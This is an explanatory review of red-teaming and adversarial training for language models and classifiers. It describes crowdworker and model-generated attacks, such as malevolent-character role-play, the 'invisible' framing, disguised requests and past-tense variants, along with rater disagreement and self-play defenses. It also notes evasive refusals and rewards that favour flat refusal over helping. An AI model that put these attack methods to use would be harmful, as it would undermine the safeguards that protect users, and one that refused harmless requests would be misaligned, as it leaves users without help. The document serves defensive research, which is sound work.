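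They used the choices to train a preference model, which scores a reply higher the less harmful it seems. The workers attacked four types of assistant, two of which used this model.

| Type | How it produces a reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | Continues from one example conversation |
| Prompted | Continues from 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior |
| Rejection sampling | Writes 16 replies and offers the two that the preference model scores as least harmful |
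| RLHF | Has been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that the preference model scores highly |

The project therefore included a fix followed by a new round of attacks. The preference model was trained on attacks against the largest prompted assistant, which received 17,739 of them. Workers then attacked the assistants built using the preference model.

Models with rejection sampling were the hardest to break, although Ganguli and colleagues say they tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The prompted assistant was no harder to break than the plain one, which surprised the researchers because the same kind of prompt had reduced toxic output in earlier tests with fixed questions. A defense that works on fixed questions may do little against people who can change their approach.

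RLHF gave less consistent results. According to the preference model's scores, RLHF assistants became harder to break as they grew larger, and the largest matched rejection sampling. The workers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The claim that larger RLHF models resist attack better therefore depends heavily on the automated scores, and the researchers had trained the assistants to score highly on that same preference model.

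#### What the workers found and missed

On average, workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. Requests for help with nonviolent misconduct, such as lying or cheating, succeeded more often than the other common kinds of attack, perhaps because the harm is subtler.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks. Some saved time by reusing a template. For example, they asked for an insult for some group beginning with a given letter, then changed the group and the letter. The differences between assistants remained after the researchers adjusted for the skill of individual workers. However, a large number of attacks from a few people may cover fewer weaknesses than one would expect from the total.

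Anthropic's staff found that the RLHF assistant would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character, but this kind of attack doesn't appear in the published data from the workers. No worker asked for harmful computer code either, although the models had been trained partly on code.

### When people disagree about an attack

Both projects needed people to decide whether an attack had worked. To find out how far such judgments agree, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks on the same scale that the attackers had used. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa:

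$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agree, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree by chance, given how often they use each rating. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Kappa was 0.32 among the attacker and three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Attackers thus disagreed with reviewers somewhat more than reviewers disagreed with each other, as in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

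If two raters each count 35% of attacks as successes, they would agree 54.5% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.49 would then mean that they actually agree about 77% of the time.

Some of this disagreement comes from raters' lack of knowledge. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that crowdworkers could tell whether instructions for making a bomb or a drug would work. Unclear standards also contribute. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. Automated judges also apply different standards to the same reply.

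### Whose judgment becomes the label?

If raters disagreed only because of carelessness, a builder could average out the disagreement by asking more people. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, created a collection for studying whether disagreement also reflects differences between groups. They took 350 conversations, most of them from people trying to provoke a chatbot, and had 123 Americans rate the bot's last reply in each. They excluded 19 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

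Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political opinions and other violations. A single "yes" made the rating unsafe. Overall, just over 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

Company safety experts also labeled the conversations, and their labels differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. The experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of all cases, while the reverse happened in 4%. The majority rule probably explains part of this difference, because a reply counts as safe even if 45 of 104 people object to it. The experts also write the rating guidelines, so they may apply them more strictly.

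#### How a panel can change the answer

*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the same data. A user suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the bot cheerfully promises to be there when the user returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called this unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among White raters, 36% called it unsafe, compared with 70% of Black raters.

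Suppose a builder asks three people whether a reply is unsafe and takes the majority verdict. If a share $p$ of the pool considers it unsafe, the chance that at least two of the three do is $3p^2(1-p) + p^3$.

| Pool of raters | Share who say unsafe | Chance that a panel of three says unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| White raters | 36% | 30% |
| All raters | 59% | 63% |
| Black raters | 70% | 78% |

A larger panel would make the label more repeatable but would not settle the disagreement. With 101 people, a panel from the first pool would almost always answer "safe" and a panel from the last would almost always answer "unsafe".

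Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and most conversations probably divide people less sharply. Across 1,340 conversations and 252 raters, they nevertheless found that race, gender and age affected ratings in combination, with particularly strong effects among South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of all racial groups responded to how harmful a conversation was, Indigenous and South Asian raters most strongly. The finding for Indigenous raters is tentative because only ten took part.

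A similar pattern appears with generated images. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), women flagged more harmful cases than men in every category, and changing the mix of raters changed which images counted as biased.

#### Separating mistakes from differences in values

Raters may disagree because one misread the instructions, because the rules are vague, or because they hold different values. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, try to distinguish these causes without asking raters to explain themselves. For each rater, they train a simple model to predict the rater's labels from a list of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition. The model treats a text as safe unless its concepts suggest otherwise. Comparing these models shows which concepts lead one rater, but not another, to object.

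The models predicted the labels of AI raters with over 80% accuracy. In the DICES ratings, the researchers found misunderstood instructions, unclear rules, and systematic differences between demographic groups. Better training can reduce mistakes, and clearer wording can help with vague rules, but differences in values require a decision about whose view should count. Oesterling and colleagues warn that a majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement alike and can silence minority views, though they accept that vague rules and differing values are often hard to tell apart.

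In builder-breaker training, that vote can also affect the repair. If a minority finds a reply offensive but the judges outvote them, the attack doesn't count as a break. The reply may even enter the training data as a safe example and teach the classifier to let similar ones through. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that relying on agreement between checkers could make them miss offense to minority groups, and all their workers were English speakers in the United States.

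A builder can instead keep the share of people who object and train the classifier to predict it. Bot-Adversarial Dialogue approximated that share by having one worker guess it on a four-level scale, whereas DICES measured it by asking more than a hundred people. A filter still has to block a reply or let it through, so the builder must choose how many objections, and from whom, are enough to block it.

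## Whether training on found failures helps beyond the attacks

Breakers are useful to a builder mainly if training on their attacks also improves the model on inputs that nobody wrote to fool it. The 2019 results left this in doubt, because Dinan and colleagues' final classifier beat the control on attacks but did worse on Wikipedia comments and ordinary offensive messages. Several later studies tested whether that trade-off is typical, mostly on tasks other than detecting offensive language.

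### Two views of adversarial data

Supporters of adversarial data collection point out that in standard data collection, people paid to write many examples tend to repeat themselves, and models learn those habits instead of the task. The best-known case is natural language inference (NLI), in which a program reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the passage makes the statement true, makes it false or leaves it open. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained a model on only the statements from two large NLI collections, SNLI and MNLI. It still labeled about 72% of SNLI and 62% of MNLI correctly, when guessing would give about a third, because the wording gave the answer away. For example, a worker who has to write a false statement may just add "not".

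Writing against a live model discourages telltale wording, because examples that rely on it will rarely fool a model that has learned it. If the builder keeps repairing the model, breakers also have to keep finding new kinds of examples. Over enough rounds, the data might cover most of what the task requires.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agree that ordinary crowdsourced collections contain too many easy, repetitive cases. But they argue that collecting a model's failures is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. If researchers keep only the examples that a model gets wrong, they discard the ones that test what it already does well, including skills that the task needs, and the remaining examples reflect the quirks of that one model.

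Bowman and Dahl warn that tests made of an existing model's failures reward researchers for building models that are different without being better. If an old model and a new one each get 10% of all questions wrong, but never the same ones, the old model scores zero on a test made of its own failures and the new one scores 100%, although they are equally accurate overall. Bowman and Dahl do see a use for contests that measure how hard it is to fool each of several systems, as long as ordinary tests continue alongside them.

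Their argument is about test data, but it also applies to training data, since a training set made up only of another model's failures would contain many odd cases and few common ones. Attenberg's team had raised a similar worry about training on a classifier's biggest mistakes. The objection is weaker if the builder adds the failures to the original examples, as Dinan and colleagues did in their loop.

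### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Nie and colleagues gave each worker a passage and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and asked for a statement that fitted the label but fooled the model. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and had up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. Other workers then checked the statements that had fooled the model. The share of attempts that fooled the model and passed this check fell from 18.3% in round 1 to 8.1% in round 2. In round 3, which added passages from news, fiction and other sources, the share was 8.6% overall and 6.9% on Wikipedia passages.

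The three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples, including many that had failed to fool the model. To test the value of these examples, the researchers used them to replace an equal number of the 943,000 examples in SNLI and MNLI. Accuracy rose by 25, 18 and 9 percentage points on held-out examples from the three rounds, and changed by no more than 0.1 points on SNLI and MNLI.

The adversarial examples helped against attacks without hurting performance on the ordinary data. However, the comparison doesn't show that the attacks caused the gain. Some of it may come from practice with longer texts, since SNLI's passages are short image captions and the new passages were several sentences long. Nobody wrote ordinary statements about the new passages, which would have helped separate the two effects.

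Adversarial examples alone were a poor substitute for ordinary ones. A model trained only on them scored 83.5% on SNLI and 86.3% on MNLI, while a model trained on those two datasets scored 92.6% and 90.8%. Part of this gap must come from the amount of training data, since the adversarial set was about a sixth as large.

Many of the same researchers then built Dynabench, an open web platform for running rounds of this kind. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) describe its first four tasks in *Dynabench*: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Responding to the main objections, they accept that purely adversarial collection can produce unnatural data and recommend mixing it with ordinary examples. To keep the data from reflecting one model's weaknesses, they suggest having people attack several models of different designs, but they admit that nobody can allow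 for models that don't exist yet.

Cost is another objection. Kiela and colleagues put the price of writing and checking an example at about $1.00 for Adversarial NLI, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They also mention that a live model might help just by giving people a reason to write more carefully. If so, examples that fail to fool the model could be as useful as those that succeed. To test this, researchers would need to include a control group and keep the failed attempts.

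### Four rounds of hate speech

The closest follow-up to the 2019 experiment in the same field is the hate speech study by Vidgen and colleagues. They trained a starting model on 468,928 entries from eleven existing collections, then ran four rounds of about 10,000 entries each, written by twenty trained annotators paid £16 an hour. Just over half of the finished dataset is hateful, so the annotators supplied nearly as many harmless examples as harmful ones, unlike the breakers of 2019.

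The table covers the four models that annotators tried to fool. Its last row gives the F1 score on test entries from round 4, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

| | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries that fooled it | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| F1 on round 4 entries | 60.9 | 60.9 | 74.8 | 76.0 |

Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate set of 3,728 test cases, rose from 60% for the starting model to 95% for the final one. False alarms rose at first, then fell. The model labeled only 67% of HateCheck's harmless cases correctly after round 1, but 93% after round 3. In the 2019 study, false alarms increased every round, so the harmless training examples probably made an important difference.

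It is less clear how much the attacks themselves contributed. Training on the first round of attacks did not improve performance on round 4, and the large improvement came from the round 2 data. A model trained on the round 2 entries alone scored 74.9 on round 4, far above the starting model, which was trained on 468,928 entries. But the researchers changed the method in round 2. They gave annotators a list of known weaknesses in hate speech classifiers to target, and had them write half of the entries by minimally editing an existing entry so that its label flipped, for example by replacing an ethnic group with "the local council". Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's answers.

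The edits may therefore have helped more than the attempts to fool a model. They also make the fooling rates harder to interpret, because half of the entries from round 2 on came from people who couldn't see whether they had fooled the model. The list of weaknesses overlapped with the ones HateCheck tests for, and Vidgen and colleagues warn that the test may not be fully independent. They had no control group writing the same number of entries without a model, so the study shows that the whole process worked but can't separate the effects of its parts.

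### A randomized trial

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) designed an experiment to isolate the effect of the live model. In their reading task, a program receives a passage and a question and has to mark the words in the passage that answer the question. The passages were the first 100 words of 10,000 Wikipedia articles.

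The researchers randomly assigned 741 question writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar network called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model to fool. All three groups saw the same passages and nearly the same instructions, and writers earned $0.75 per passage for writing five questions. Writers in the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question the model got wrong, so they could double their pay. Including pilot studies, the project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

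#### Matching the datasets

Each group wrote about 50,000 questions, but the researchers trained on far fewer to make the training sets comparable. For example, if three of the five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, they put those three into a "fooled" set. They then drew three of the same five at random for a second set, and three of the control group's questions about that passage at random for a third. All three sets therefore had the same passages and the same number of questions per passage, with about 11,300 training questions in each set. The researchers did the same for ELECTRA, with about 14,600 in each.

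The second set tests whether only successful attacks are valuable. If so, the fooled set should produce the best models. If instead trying to fool a model changes how people write, the random set should do about as well.

#### What the models learned

The researchers trained each of three networks, BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, ten times on each set, then tested them on questions from other sources. Three of the test sets came from *Beat the AI* (2020), in which Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues paid people to write questions that fooled RoBERTa, BERT and an older reading model called BiDAF. Another 12 came from a competition and ranged from trivia to biomedicine. One of those, DROP, was also built by people trying to beat a model.

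The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores, the percentage of answers that match the reference answer word for word. The first and last columns are averages over several test sets. "Original" means the 23,100 existing questions on which the researchers trained the models before people attacked them.

| Training questions | 3 adversarial sets | DROP | 11 other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24.3 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
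| Fooled BERT | 32.8 | 34.1 | 38.3 |
| Random, from the same writers | 33.5 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| Original only | 26.7 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| Original and standard | 28.7 | 40.2 | 48.4 |
| Original and fooled BERT | 36.9 | 43.3 | 42.1 |
| Original and random | 37.0 | 46.5 | 47.1 |

Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa against other people's attacks. Adding questions that had fooled BERT to the original training data raised RoBERTa's scores on the three adversarial test sets by 9.1, 9.3 and 6.2 points more than adding standard questions did. This is a form of generalization, because different people had written the test questions to fool different models.

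On each of the other 11 test sets, RoBERTa scored lower when trained on questions that had fooled a model than when trained on standard questions, whether or not the training also included the original data. Adding the model-fooling questions to the original data lowered the average score on those sets to 42.1, from 47.4 with the original data alone.

BERT also scored significantly better after training on standard questions than on the fooled set on 9 of the 12 sets, by more than 10 points on at least six of them. But its results after training on the fooled set varied by several points between runs, so unstable training may explain some of the gap. The benefits against attacks were also less consistent than for RoBERTa. ELECTRA, for instance, gained nothing on the adversarial sets from questions that people had written to fool it.

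#### Why successful attacks were worse than failed ones

The random set did about as well as the fooled set on adversarial tests and better on nearly everything else. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. This fits the suggestion that a live model mainly changes how people write.

Selecting the successes may have done harm because it gave the model fewer examples of some very common kinds of question. BERT was apparently good at finding dates and names, so its attackers asked about them less. In validation sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the standard questions began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that had fooled BERT. The counts for "who" were 220, 182 and 159. Bowman and Dahl had predicted this loss of coverage.

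Wrong reference answers may be another cause, because they make a correct model look fooled, as in the Language Edition. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions in this study. Bartolo and colleagues had three people try each question in their validation and test data, and for between 12% and 17% of the questions, none of the three gave the expected answer. Some of those questions may have been valid but very hard. Nie and colleagues found that successful attacks were much more useful for training when other people had confirmed the label. Kaushik and colleagues did not measure how much such errors contributed.

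The trial had only one round. Workers attacked the same two models throughout, and the researchers never repaired a model and sent it back.

### Twenty rounds

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that the benefits would appear only after many rounds, rather than one to three, because each round covers some of what a task requires. Running 20 rounds of a full-sized project would have been too slow and expensive, so they limited the task to statements about ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as the nature of sound, an experiment on yellow fever and the childhood of Michael Faraday.

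They collected data under three conditions at the same time, with different workers in each.

| Condition | What the worker sees |
|---|---|
| No model | Nothing to fool |
| Static model | The same model in all 20 rounds |
| Dynamic model | A model retrained after every round on the data so far |

Each condition produced 550 statements per round, and a round took about a day. Workers with a model to fool earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it and passed a later check. At least three other people labeled every statement. The researchers kept a statement if the first three agreed or, when they didn't, if four out of five did. After 20 rounds, this left 7,684 statements written with no model, 7,102 with the static model and 6,911 with the dynamic one. The sets written with a model included statements that had not fooled it.

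The fooling rate stayed roughly level for the static model and fell for the dynamic one. As in 2019, this suggests that the repairs worked against new attacks, but it is little evidence of whether they helped on other inputs.

#### The experts' test

To measure performance on other inputs, three of the researchers wrote 680 new statements about the ten paragraphs, and five outside experts wrote another 320. They had no model to fool, and aimed for difficult but fair statements with a wide range of reasoning and sentence structure. The researchers dropped 21 statements on which too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. People labeled the rest correctly 93.2% of the time.

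After four rounds, the model trained on ordinary statements was ahead. It then leveled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. At the end, models trained on the dynamic data made 26% fewer errors than those trained on the ordinary data. The best of them got 84.4% of the 979 statements right, which implies about 79% for the ordinary data, a difference of roughly 50 mistakes. Models trained on the static data came in between, and all three differences were statistically significant.

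This is the best evidence that repeated attacks can help on inputs that nobody wrote to fool a model. The test may still have favored the adversarial data somewhat, because the researchers running the study wrote most of the test statements and wanted them to be challenging, like the ones breakers write. A test of easier, everyday statements might have shown a smaller gap.

An adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues argue that it was still better value, because adding ordinary statements had almost stopped improving the model. The early rounds suggest that ordinary statements are better value for someone who can afford only a few hundred examples.

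#### More varied statements

Wallace and colleagues compared equal numbers of statements from each condition and found that the dynamic ones used slightly more distinct words, about 4,300 compared with 4,000. They were also longer, averaging 12.1 words instead of 10.1, and their grammar became more complex over the rounds. Bowman and Dahl had expected attacks to make data less diverse. A model that saw only the statements guessed 69.7% of the labels correctly, compared with 75.4% for ordinary data, so the labels were harder to predict from the wording alone.

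The static condition only partly shared these advantages. Its statements were slightly more alike than those written with no model. People who attack an unchanging model can keep using the same trick, as the players of Beat the Machine did. This is the narrowing that Bowman and Dahl feared, and repairing the model seems to have prevented it.

#### Ten paragraphs

All of these gains were on new statements about the same ten paragraphs, and each final model had trained on about 700 examples per paragraph. The researchers also tested the models on part of MNLI and on HANS, a set that targets known shortcuts in NLI. On both tests, the three conditions scored about the same as one another and as the starting model, so twenty rounds of attacks had not measurably improved inference in general.

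Wallace and colleagues hope that applying the same method to many more passages would produce more general skill. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it. A project with thousands of passages would need either far more statements or far fewer per passage.

### How far the two results agree

The two studies differ most obviously in the number of rounds. Ordinary data also did better in the early rounds of the 20-round study, so the one-round trial might have stopped too soon. But even the one-round trial's smaller training sets had 11,300 questions, more than Wallace and colleagues collected in any condition. Those questions covered about 3,400 passages, with roughly three questions each, while the 20-round study had about 700 statements for each of its ten paragraphs. The amount of data per passage may matter as much as the number of rounds, and neither study varied one while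 holding the other fixed.

Repairing the model between rounds explains only part of the disagreement. It made the data more varied and the final model more accurate, but training on data from the static condition, where the model never changed, also beat training on ordinary data in the end.

The teams also differed in what they did with failed attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained on every statement that passed the check, whether or not it fooled the model, and started from a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary data. In the randomized trial, the nearest equivalent was training on the original data plus the random adversarial questions. RoBERTa trained this way averaged 47.1 on the 11 other sets, only 1.3 points below its score with standard questions. The large losses came from training on successful attacks alone. Builders can avoid much of the harm by keeping failed attacks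 and ordinary examples in the training data.

The evidence mostly suggests that attacks also help models other than the one they were aimed at. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on questions that had fooled the much weaker BiDAF, then tested it on questions that it couldn't answer after ordinary training. It scored an F1 of 39.9, where F1 measures the overlap in words between its answers and the correct ones. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa itself gave 41.0. In the randomized trial, RoBERTa gained more from attacks on BERT than BERT did. Wallace and colleagues also trained ALBERT, a network that nobody had attacked, and it reached 85.8% on the experts' test with the dynamic data and 83.1% with the ordinary data. This advantage was smaller than for the model under attack.

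Kaushik and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on new questions that the control group wrote about the same kind of Wikipedia passages. These were ordinary questions on familiar material, much like the experts' statements in the other study, but here RoBERTa scored highest after standard training, at 74.4%, compared with 72.5% after training on random adversarial questions and 67.9% on those that had fooled a model. This is possibly because the control group wrote both the standard training questions and the test. In the other study, crowdworkers wrote the training statements, while researchers wrote the test and made it hard on purpose. The two tasks also differ, and nobody has run both designs on the same task.

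The studies' results on text from other sources are closer than their headlines suggest. Training on adversarial data made no difference in the outside tests by Wallace and colleagues, and usually made results worse in those by Kaushik and colleagues. Neither finding rules out a benefit on some other kind of text, because no training method can guarantee good results on new sources without assumptions about how they resemble the old ones.

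### Evidence from newer language models

All of these experiments used networks from 2021 or earlier, which learned each task from thousands of labeled examples. Current language models can do many such tasks from instructions alone, so the balance of benefits and drawbacks may have changed. A search of research preprints found no study from 2025 or 2026 that uses current language models to repeat the comparison between training examples people wrote to fool a model and examples people wrote without one. A few recent studies address parts of the question.

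Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, compared training language models of 4 to 14 billion parameters on hard problems and on random ones. They had each model try every problem in a collection several times, then trained it on the tenth it failed most often and trained other copies on a random tenth. On school mathematics, the hard problems raised accuracy 1 to 5 percentage points more than the random ones. The differences were larger on puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, but each model trained on only about a dozen of those puzzles.

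The advantage depends partly on the training method. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes the better ones more likely. If every answer in the group is right, none is better than the others and the model learns nothing from them. This soon happens with easy problems, but the model keeps giving a mix of right and wrong answers to hard ones.

This supports the idea that a model learns most from what it can't yet do reliably. But the problems came from an existing collection with known answers, so no breaker could distort the mix of topics or supply a wrong label. The evidence for wider benefits is also weak. On a harder mathematics competition with 15 questions, the model trained on hard problems solved 6 within eight tries, and the one trained on random problems solved 5.

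In robotics, *Adversarial Data Collection* (2025) describes collecting demonstrations by disturbing the scene and changing the spoken or written instructions while a person steers a robot through a task. Robots trained on these demonstrations coped better with unfamiliar layouts and ambiguous instructions than robots trained on larger conventional collections. The method makes each demonstration more varied rather than looking for a trained model's failures, so its success suggests that some of the benefit of adversarial data could come from variety alone.

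Training against attacks also doesn't have to damage a language model's other abilities. *Loyal Agents* (2026) reports adversarial training meant to make a model protect the interests of the person it acts for. After the training, the model scored slightly higher on three mathematics tests and one story comprehension test, with school mathematics rising from 88.9% to 92.6%. This was a single training run on one small model, and the paper doesn't compare it with the same amount of ordinary training, which might have raised the scores just as much.

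Attacks on chatbots show that training can also change a model too little. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that models trained against one set of harmful requests remain open to very simple variations, such as the same request in the past tense or in another language. It attributes this to training sets that are too small and uniform to represent everything a user might type. It proposes using a second model to generate a much wider range of harmful prompts for training, more than any team of human breakers could write by hand.

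## Training an attacking model and a defending model together

Human breakers are slow and expensive. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) report in *MART* that more than 350 people attacked Meta's Llama 2 chatbot during its development, writing prompts in 14 batches over several months. A language model can write far more attacks in far less time, and a builder can retrain it whenever the target changes. But people can't read hundreds of thousands of the target's replies, so a program has to judge them. The attacks are also harder to keep varied, because training an attacker to succeed can teach it to repeat whatever worked first.

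### One model writes questions for another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also served as the attacker, writing the questions. A smaller model, trained on the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue conversations, classified the chatbot's replies as offensive or not. In the simplest version, the researchers gave the attacker the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, and it generated 500,000 different questions by continuing the list. The classifier flagged the replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7%.

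The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the attacker for questions whose replies the judge classified as offensive. To keep the questions varied, they added a penalty for diverging from the original model. With the weakest penalty, the questions drew offensive replies over 40% of the time, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it was an effective attack. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as the ones people wrote for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue.

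People and models also found different failures. About 36% of the human questions were themselves offensive, compared with at most 19% of the model's. Of the 100 phrases most closely linked to offensive replies, 37 didn't appear in the human dataset. Some failures had a fixable cause, such as an offensive joke that occurred 546 times in Gopher's training data. Perez and colleagues suggested training the two models together, but they did not retrain the chatbot and attack it again.

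### Alternating attack and repair

MART trained an attacking model and a defending model together over four rounds, each with four steps. Both models started from the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, which the researchers had taught to follow instructions but had given little safety training. People wrote about 2,400 attack prompts, some to start the attacker off and the rest for testing.

1. The attacker reads prompts that worked in the previous round and writes similar ones.
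2. The target answers them, and two reward models score each answer, one for safety and one for helpfulness.
3. Prompts that drew unsafe answers become training examples for the attacker.
4. Answers that score well on both safety and helpfulness become training examples for the target.

In the fix step of the 2019 experiment, the builder trained on the classifier's failures with corrected labels. MART's target model instead learns mainly from prompts it already answered well. Ge and colleagues partly compensated for this by adding a safety warning to the prompts in the first round, which produced better answers, and by sampling several answers to each prompt in the last round.

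The table shows the share of answers that the safety reward model counted as violations.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people for the project | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| From Anthropic's public data | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New prompts from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

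The attacker kept up with the target in round 2 but then fell behind. By round 4, too few attacks worked to provide enough training data, so the researchers stopped. They thought further progress would need human breakers or other kinds of automated attack. Helpfulness fell by 3 to 4% on their own test between rounds 1 and 4.

On the project's own test prompts, violations fell by 84.7% according to the reward model but by only 53.7%, from 17.2% to 8.0%, according to human raters. The same reward model had chosen the training examples, so the target may have learned to get high scores from it. This probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the reward model also flagged only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which had no part in the training. It seems to overcount violations by a weak model and undercount them by a safer one.

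### Self-play with a single model

With reinforcement learning, a round of attack and defense can be as short as a single training step. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

The attacker receives a plain request and rewrites it. If the request is harmful, the attacker tries to disguise it so that the defender will comply. If it is harmless, the attacker tries to make it look suspicious so that the defender will refuse. Half of the requests are harmless, because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything. In both roles, the model first writes reasoning that its opponent doesn't see.

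#### The rewards

A separate judge model, WildGuard, answers three yes-or-no questions. Let $q = 1$ if the rewritten request is harmful, $h = 1$ if the reply is harmful, and $f = 1$ if the reply is a refusal, with each equal to 0 otherwise. The defender's reward from the game can then be written as

$$G = r_{\text{harm}}(1 - 2h) + r_{\text{ref}}\,(1 - 2|q - f|)$$

The first term adds $r_{\text{harm}}$ points for a harmless reply and subtracts them for a harmful one. The second adds $r_{\text{ref}}$ points if the defender refuses a harmful request or answers a harmless one, and subtracts them if it does the opposite. The full rewards for defender and attacker are

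$$R_D = G + F_D, \qquad R_A = -G + F_A + V$$

$F_D$ and $F_A$ reward each role for keeping its private reasoning separate from its answer. $V$ rewards the attacker for preserving the original request's intent, so that the request does not change from harmful to harmless or the reverse.

Suppose $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{ref}}$ are both one point. The main outcomes are then worth the following.

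| Request | Reply | Defender's game reward | Attacker's game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

These rules favor a flat refusal over a harmless attempt to help, such as pointing an angry user to a legal way to settle a dispute.

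#### One training step

1. The program freezes a copy of the current model and draws a batch of requests.
2. The model, as attacker, rewrites half of them. The other half go to the defender unchanged.
3. The model, as defender, answers them all, and the judge labels the results.
4. The program calculates how much better or worse than average each output was for its role.
5. It adjusts the shared parameters to make the better outputs more likely, and starts again with the updated model.

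For step 4, the program computes an advantage for each token (a word or word fragment) at position $t$ in an output by role $P$:

$$A_{P,t} = R_P - \beta \sum_{i=t}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability the current model gives to token $y_i$, given the preceding tokens, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i)$ is the probability under the original model. The sum penalizes outputs that the original model would have found unlikely, and $\beta$, set to 0.01, controls the size of the penalty. The program then subtracts the mean advantage for that role and divides by the standard deviation. If it pooled the two roles, then whenever the defender was winning consistently, nearly all its outputs would score above the shared mean and nearly all the attacker's would score below it. Liu and colleagues found this separate scaling critical for training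 one model on opposite rewards.

Training took 200 steps, roughly two to four hours on four GPUs. The researchers mixed in supervised training on the model's own earlier answers, because the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

#### Comparison with fixed training data

The researchers trained other copies only as defenders, on a fixed set of requests, to test whether an adapting attacker helps. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. "Chat score" is the share of comparisons with GPT-4o that the model won, after a correction for length.

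| Training | Disguised harmful requests that worked | Disguised harmless requests answered | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with chat data | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with chat data | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play reduced successful attacks far more than training on fixed data did, but it also made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. Training on chat data restored the model's conversational ability but reversed some of the safety improvement.

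The advantage was less consistent on other tests and models. Without chat data, self-play did better than defender-only training on at least eight of nine safety measures for each of three models: Qwen 7B, Qwen 14B and Llama 8B. With chat data, it did better on seven of the nine for Qwen 14B, but only three for Qwen 7B and two for Llama 8B. Many of these differences were small.

The comparison may also exaggerate the value of an adapting attacker. The fixed training set appears to have contained only plain requests, whereas the self-play model was also trained on disguised ones. Some of its advantage on disguised requests could come from training on such requests, even if the attacker hadn't adapted. A fixed set of attacks from an earlier attacker would have been a better control.

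Self-play also helped against automated attackers not used in training. Attacks that refine a single prompt over several tries succeeded 10.8% of the time against the 14-billion-parameter model, down from 21.8%. Attacks spread over several conversation turns achieved 66% of the harmful goals tested, down from 76%.

### What the equilibrium result assumes

Liu and colleagues prove that if the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy, the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt.

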